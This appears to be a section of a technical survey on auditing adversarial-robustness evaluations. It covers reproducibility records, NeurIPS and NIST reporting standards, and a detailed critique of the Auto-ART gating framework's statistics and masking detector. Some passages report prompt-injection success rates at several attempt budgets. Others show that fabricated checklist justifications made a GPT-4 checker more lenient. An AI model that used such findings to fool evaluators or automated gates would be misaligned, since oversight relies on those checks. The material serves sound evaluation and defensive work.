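Success rates at several attempt budgets are more informative than a single figure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because some cases are much harder to break than others. An evaluator therefore has to measure success at larger budgets instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

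If a check requires a single attacker, developers could also tune their defence to it. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their own automated attacks as a target in this way. As one safeguard, someone else could run a newer attacker, with a search budget set in advance, after the developers submit the final model.

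## Checking the report and automated pass or fail verdicts

Most people who rely on a robustness evaluation never see the attack run. They must decide whether to believe the robust accuracy or attack success rate (ASR) based on a report and perhaps some code. Software can check that the report is complete and consistent. It can also turn the results into a pass or fail verdict, which could, for example, block the release of a model whose robust accuracy is too low.

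### What others need to repeat an evaluation

| Item | What software can record | How a program can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The norm, ε and access that the attack used | Measure the saved perturbations against ε |
| Attack code | Package versions and the exact revision of the code | Install that version and repeat a few attacks |
| Settings | Every value in use, including the library's defaults | Compare them with the logged steps and passes |
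| Random seeds | Seeds for the attack, the model and the choice of inputs | Repeat the run and compare the results |
| Sample selection | An identifier for every input | Repeat the selection from its seed |
| Computation | Hardware, time, queries and passes | Check that the parts add up to the total |
| Per-sample results | Altered inputs, outputs and verdicts | Run the model again on the saved inputs |
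| Uncertainty | The number of inputs and repeated runs | Recalculate the interval from the per-sample results |

A program can easily check that each item is present. This catches omissions, but a field that reads "adaptive attack: yes" would pass no matter what the researchers ran. The tests in the last column are stronger because they compare the report with files or with a new run.

The most direct test of a report uses its per-sample results. A short script can check every reported success on saved images, and a different judge can rescore a language model's saved replies.

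Software should record the settings after the library has filled in its defaults. A configuration file that lists only the values the evaluator changed would not show that one version of APGD restarts five times by default and another once. The record should also include software versions alongside the seeds.

A log can't show work that researchers did outside it. They may have tried several attacks on the test images before they turned logging on, or trained ten versions of a defence and reported the best one. A seed lets others repeat a selection, but it doesn't prove that the researchers chose the seed before they saw any results.

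A person also needs to check the threat model. Carlini and colleagues note that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attack that exceeds the stated budget may reveal a practical weakness, but it does not break the defence, because the defenders never claimed to withstand it.

### General reporting standards and attacks

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires researchers to append a checklist to their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the 2024 version, which has 15 questions. Researchers answer yes, no or not applicable and justify each answer. Five of the questions cover much of the table above: the information needed to reproduce the results, access to code and data, experimental settings, error bars and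 computing resources.

None of the 15 questions is about the threat model or whether the attack suits the defence. The question about safeguards concerns the responsible release of risky models and data. Researchers who tested a defence with ten badly chosen steps of PGD could truthfully answer yes to all five questions on reproducibility, and others could reproduce the misleading result exactly.

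*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a narrower standard for how AI developers report tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A reviewer marks each criterion as satisfied (1 point), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three developers' reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. The tests STREAM covers measure what a model can do, so a report's high score is not evidence that the model's refusals withstand attack. The grading scheme could suit attack reports, but someone would have to write the criteria.

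In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for comment until the end of March. It offers voluntary practices for testing language models and agents on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the guide's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft focuses on capabilities but notes that many of its practices also apply to robustness.

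Several of those practices would help someone reading a jailbreak evaluation, including documenting the protocol's settings, looking for bugs, publishing results for individual test items and releasing transcripts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should go further on repeated runs. The university's researchers ran each task five times and found that, of two agents with the same accuracy, one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails different tasks each time. This difference also matters for jailbreaks when an attacker can retry.

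NIST has also published a statistical companion, NIST AI 800-3. It uses a family of regression models to estimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores, with data from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These estimates account for sampling error but cannot correct for a weak attack.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, built on the NIST draft with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this as the group's first guidance on best practice. The guidance explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, even when the testing is automated, but some of its advice still applies. It recommends that evaluators validate automatic scoring against human judgements on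 a representative sample and document every change they make while improving a prompt.

Logging software can produce part of the record these standards call for. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, logs the task, model, settings and package versions for each run, and the messages, reply and score for every sample. The log includes an attack's queries if the attack runs inside the evaluation, but if someone computed a jailbreak suffix elsewhere and pasted it in, the log contains the suffix and not the search that produced it.

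### A language model that checks the checklist

Goldberg and colleagues tested whether a language model could verify answers to the NeurIPS checklist. Before the 2024 submission deadline, researchers could upload a paper to a GPT-4 assistant. For each checklist question, the assistant read the answer, the justification and the paper, then returned comments and a score, which reviewers never saw.

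All 234 submissions received a "needs improvement" mark on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half received it on 12 or more, which is too often for the mark to separate good reports from bad ones. Still, of the 63 participants who completed the surveys before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful and the same share planned to change something. Among the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccuracies and 14 said the assistant was too strict. One researcher said it had mistaken a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the set-up.

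These opinions do not establish the rates of false alarms and missed faults. Measuring those rates would require papers with independently verified checklist answers. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) had earlier compared a model's answers with labels assigned by a computer science student, though the models of the time could not read entire papers. Goldberg and colleagues planted some errors in checklists, but only to tune the assistant's instructions.

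The assistant was also somewhat inconsistent. Researchers submitted 40 papers twice. On questions where they had changed neither the answer nor the justification, the verdict stayed the same 81% of the time, improved 7% and got worse 12%. Changes elsewhere in the paper may explain some of the different verdicts.

A bigger problem for automatic verdicts is that the assistant could be fooled. In a separate test, Goldberg and colleagues used AI to rewrite the justifications and found that fabricated ones made the assistant significantly more lenient. Honest researchers also had an incentive to write more, and when they revised a justification between submissions, they more than doubled its length over half the time.

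A current model would probably misread fewer papers than GPT-4 did. But the assistant ignored external links, so it could not look at the code, and a better model with the same restriction still could not check whether a paper describes its attack accurately. A checker for robustness reports should therefore work from the configuration, log and saved inputs wherever possible, and quote the exact line that supports each finding.

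### How Auto-ART reaches a verdict

Auto-ART, an open-source framework that Talluri released in April 2026, goes beyond checking documents. It screens a model, attacks it, compares the results with thresholds and matches the results to the requirements of various standards and laws. It can write them in SARIF, a common format for warnings from code-analysis tools, so that a company's release process can stop automatically when a model fails.

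The screening stage computes two numbers. The first, which Talluri calls FOSC, is the average length of the loss gradient over a set of images X:

$$\text{FOSC}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x,y}\|\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\|_2 .$$

A value above 0.1 signals gradient masking. The second number, the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), involves no attack. It uses the features in the network's second-to-last layer and compares the average distance between the centres of different classes, d_inter, with the average distance of images from the centre of their own class, d_intra:

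$$\text{RDI}=\frac{d_{\text{inter}}-d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}+10^{-8}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the class centres are 10 units apart and images lie 4 units from their own centre, RDI is 0.6. Talluri labels values above 0.7 as high robustness and values from 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate.

Auto-ART then runs attacks in several norms, and an example configuration sets three conditions for a pass. Robust accuracy must be at least 40%, ASR at most 60%, and there must be no masking alarm. A separate security score combines ordinary accuracy, the mean ASR over all attacks and the share of images with a robustness certificate:

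$$S=0.4\,\text{Acc}+0.4\,(1-\overline{\text{ASR}})+0.2\,\text{CertRob}.$$

Talluri tested the framework on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and on 12 configurations known to mask gradients. The main results were as follows.

| Measurement | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Masking configurations detected | 11 of 12 (95% interval 64% to 100%) |
| Agreement between the RDI and AutoAttack rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.82 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.93) |
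| Fall in robust accuracy from ℓ∞ to the average over norms | 12.3 points |
| Fall in robust accuracy from ℓ∞ to the worst norm | 23.5 points |
| Speed-up from screening | About 30-fold |
| Speed-up of the whole process | 5.3- to 6.3-fold |

Kendall's τ compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

### Rechecking the masking detector

Talluri's FOSC is different from the original stationarity condition of the same name, which measures how far an attack is from converging within its budget. A long gradient is not a sign of masking, and a network that masks its gradients by making them zero would have a Talluri FOSC of zero, the best possible value.

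The paper describes a second rule that raises an alarm if at least two of three signals fire: FOSC, a gap between white-box and black-box attacks, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. A zero gradient probably stays at zero under a little noise, so only the gap would fire and the network would still pass. The paper is also inconsistent about this rule, since its outline of the algorithm uses FOSC alone and its summary of the component tests replaces noise sensitivity with RDI.

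Across the ten leaderboard models, FOSC rises as robust accuracy falls, from 0.04 for a model with 70.69% robust accuracy to 0.14 for the one with 43.21%. The detector flags the two least robust models, but Talluri gives no independent evidence that either masks its gradients, such as a stronger attack that lowers its accuracy well below the AutoAttack figure. Their FOSC may be higher only because less robust networks react more strongly to small changes.

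Comparing numbers within the paper would not reveal this problem. A language model could detect that the formula differs from the one in the cited literature. A more convincing check would be to run the detector on a network whose gradient is known to be zero and see whether it flags the network. Auto-ART comes with more than 346 automated tests, but a test suite can catch this mistake only if it includes such a case.

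The detection rate of 11 out of 12 is weak evidence for a different reason. Talluri chose the threshold of 0.1 so that the detector would find at least 92% of these same 12 configurations, so the result was guaranteed. Any detector can find all 12 if its threshold is low enough, but lowering the threshold also produces more false alarms, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

The gate found 92% of the known cases of masking. The abstract instead says that it correctly identified masking in 92% of flagged configurations, which would mean that 92% of its flags were right. These two rates can be very different. Suppose a detector screens 12 models that mask their gradients and 100 that do not. If it flags 11 of the 12 and 10 of the 100, only 11 of its 21 flags, or 52%, are right.

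Talluri acknowledges that the thresholds came from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and may need recalibrating elsewhere. He argues that stable results over five random seeds reduce the concern. But the seeds vary only the sampled images and the attacks' starting points, not the models. A program could detect models used in both tuning and testing if the evaluation recorded an identifier for each model at both stages.

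When recalculated, the exact 95% interval for 11 out of 12 is 61.5% to 99.8%, slightly wider than the paper reports. A more serious error is the paper's claim that the full gate detects significantly more cases than any single signal, with p < 0.001. FOSC alone found 75% of the cases, or nine of 12. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives p = 0.59 for the difference between 11 and nine. Even for RDI alone, which found five of 12, p is about 0.03, well above the paper's own corrected threshold of 0.0024. Counting every configuration five times, once per seed, would produce smaller p-values, but the repeats are not independent. A script could run this check from the published percentages.

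### Rechecking the rankings, gaps and speed

RDI agrees with AutoAttack slightly better than reported. The two put 42 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models in the same order, which gives τ = 0.87 instead of 0.82. The published value may be an average over the five seeds. The more important limitation is that all ten models come from a leaderboard of defended networks. An undefended network can also separate its classes well on ordinary images, so RDI might give a high score to a model with no robustness at all. Adding one undefended network would have tested this with little extra work.

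The abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points. In the body, 23.5 points is the fall from ℓ∞ to the worst norm, and the gap between average and worst is 23.5 − 12.3 = 11.2 points. A program that only searched the body for the abstract's number would find it and report agreement. Catching the mistake requires comparing what each number measures, which a language model can do.

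Both falls also depend on the budgets. The set-up lists several budgets for each norm, up to 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 10 in ℓ1, but does not specify which produced the two averages. A large enough ℓ1 budget would make any model look fragile, so the size of the fall means little without knowing the budget.

Simple arithmetic reveals the error in the screening speed-up. For the largest network in the timing table, FOSC and RDI take 3.1 and 11.8 seconds, a total of 14.9 seconds, while AutoAttack takes 5,420 seconds, or 364 times as long. For the smallest network the ratio is 292, yet the table gives a speed-up of about 30 for every network. Elsewhere, the paper compares 12 seconds for RDI with 360 seconds for AutoAttack, a ratio of 30, but 360 seconds is only a fifteenth of the 5,420 seconds in the timing table. Another table names PGD as the baseline instead of AutoAttack.

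The speed-ups for the whole process do follow from the timings, but they compare AutoAttack with a different set of attacks, so the two processes may not be equally thorough. Talluri attributes the speed-ups to the gate, which sends flagged models to a shorter, targeted evaluation. But the gate flagged none of the eight leaderboard models built on the two larger architectures in the timing table.

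The paper contains several smaller inconsistencies that automatic checks could find.

| Statement | Conflict | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 models, 9 attacks and 20 strengths make 180 configurations | The product is 2,880 | Arithmetic |
| All nine sources in the literature review are peer-reviewed | The paper's own list includes a toolkit without a published paper | Comparing passages |
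| An appendix tests how sensitive the results are to the RDI thresholds | None of the appendices does | Following cross-references |
| The ten models are the leaderboard's top ten | The best has 71.07% robust accuracy, while Bunzel's list of the same leaderboard starts at 75.28% | Comparing with the leaderboard |
| AutoAttack cut robust accuracy by more than 10 points for over 50 models | Croce and Hein found cuts that large for 13 of 49 deterministic models | Reading the cited paper |

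Automatic checks of this kind also raise false alarms. One of the component tests has a detection rate of 88%, which a consistency checker would flag because no whole number out of 12 gives 88%. But the paper averages over five seeds, and 53 detections in 60 trials round to 88%, so the figure is possible. As with a warning from an attack log, someone has to look into each finding before treating it as an error.

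### What a gate should decide

A pass or fail gate has to check both whether the evaluation is sound and whether the model is robust enough. Auto-ART's example configuration combines these checks by failing any model that triggers the masking alarm. The model with 43.21% robust accuracy would fail only because of this alarm, which may be false. It would meet the 40% robust accuracy requirement, and its ASR would also pass, at about 48% given its 83.34% accuracy without an attack.

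A network with zero gradients would pass the masking check, so the verdict would depend on whether one of the later attacks could work despite them. Screening should remove this uncertainty before the attacks begin.

A masking alarm should therefore produce a separate outcome, such as "evaluation inconclusive", and lead to a retest with a better attack. Calling it a failure blames the model for what may be a flaw in the test, and gives developers a reason to suppress the alarm instead of investigating it.

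Talluri also illustrates the gate with a model that has 70.69% robust accuracy in ℓ∞. He writes that testing only this norm would pass the model at a 40% threshold, while testing the worst norm reveals a gap of 23.5 points and downgrades it. Subtracting the gap leaves about 47%, which is still above the threshold, so the multi-norm test provides useful information here but would not change the verdict.

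The security score has a more serious weakness because it averages over attacks. Suppose a model has 95% ordinary accuracy and no certificates, and nine attacks fail completely while a tenth succeeds on every image. The mean ASR is 10%, so the model scores 0.38 + 0.36 = 0.74 despite having no robustness. A second model with 85% accuracy, on which all ten attacks succeed 35% of the time, scores 0.34 + 0.26 = 0.60. Adding weak attacks raises the score further. A gate should instead use the share of inputs that survive every attack.

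A gate that compares only the observed ASR with the limit can also pass a model after too few attempts. For AI agents, Auto-ART requires an ASR below 5% on attacks that hide instructions in web pages or in documents the agent retrieves. If none of 20 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be almost 14% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5% at the same confidence takes 59 attempts without a success, assuming the attempts are independent.

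Setting a pass or fail limit requires a judgement about risk. A robust accuracy of 40% may be good for a research model but unacceptable in a medical device. Software can apply a limit consistently, but somebody has to justify it for each use.

### What a compliance mapping shows

Auto-ART's last stage matches each test to documents such as the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and two lists of security risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. An organisation can then see which of its tests concern a given requirement and which requirements have no test. This helps with planning and saves an auditor time, but it does not establish that a test worked, that the model did well, or that the organisation complies. The mapping takes 0.3 seconds for each of the three networks that Talluri timed, which is consistent with a lookup table.

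Mapping test results to Article 15 of the AI Act does not determine whether a system complies with it. The article requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. The article does not specify an attack, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. Auto-ART lists worst-case accuracy and masking detection as its evidence for this article, but whether a worst-case accuracy of 47% is "appropriate" depends on what the system does, who could attack it and what other protections are in place.

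Dates in a mapping can also mislead. Talluri gives August 2026 as the date from which the high-risk obligations apply, but in November 2025 the European Commission had already proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone using such a mapping needs to check the current law.

Talluri's mapping of related standards includes ETSI EN 304 223, a European security standard for AI published in 2025, and ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical methods for assessing neural networks and went to ballot as a draft in February 2026. Under the AI Act, following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only if the standard is harmonised and listed in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements it covers. The mapping does not record which of its standards, if any, have this status.

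NIST's risk framework is voluntary and concerns organisations as much as models. Promptfoo is another tool that maps attacks to the framework, and its documentation lists the framework's measures. One of them is having a process through which users can report problems. No attack on a model can reveal whether such a process exists. NIST also states, in a separate draft on documenting AI models and data, that a claim of conformity to a voluntary standard is valid only if the document or process in question meets the requirement.

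A program could catch some of the mapping's errors. When the paper introduces the NIST framework, it cites a different document, NIST's taxonomy of attacks. It describes NIST's profile for generative AI as having 13 categories of risk and more than 400 actions in one passage, but 12 categories and more than 200 actions in another. The paper also reports 90% coverage of OWASP's top ten risks for language models, apparently by counting eight risks as fully covered and two as half covered. But that percentage isn't based on a single list, because one passage includes system prompt leakage and weaknesses in vector databases, while another includes model theft and overreliance, which come from an older edition.

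Even an accurate mapping goes out of date. Talluri relies on the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, but Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published a draft of a new edition on November 9. The draft concentrates on attacks against AI agents and adds a separate index for them. NIST (2026) is accepting comments until December 18. A mapping should store the edition and date of every document beside each entry. When a new edition appears, a program can flag the affected entries for review, and a person can decide whether the old test still fits the new wording.
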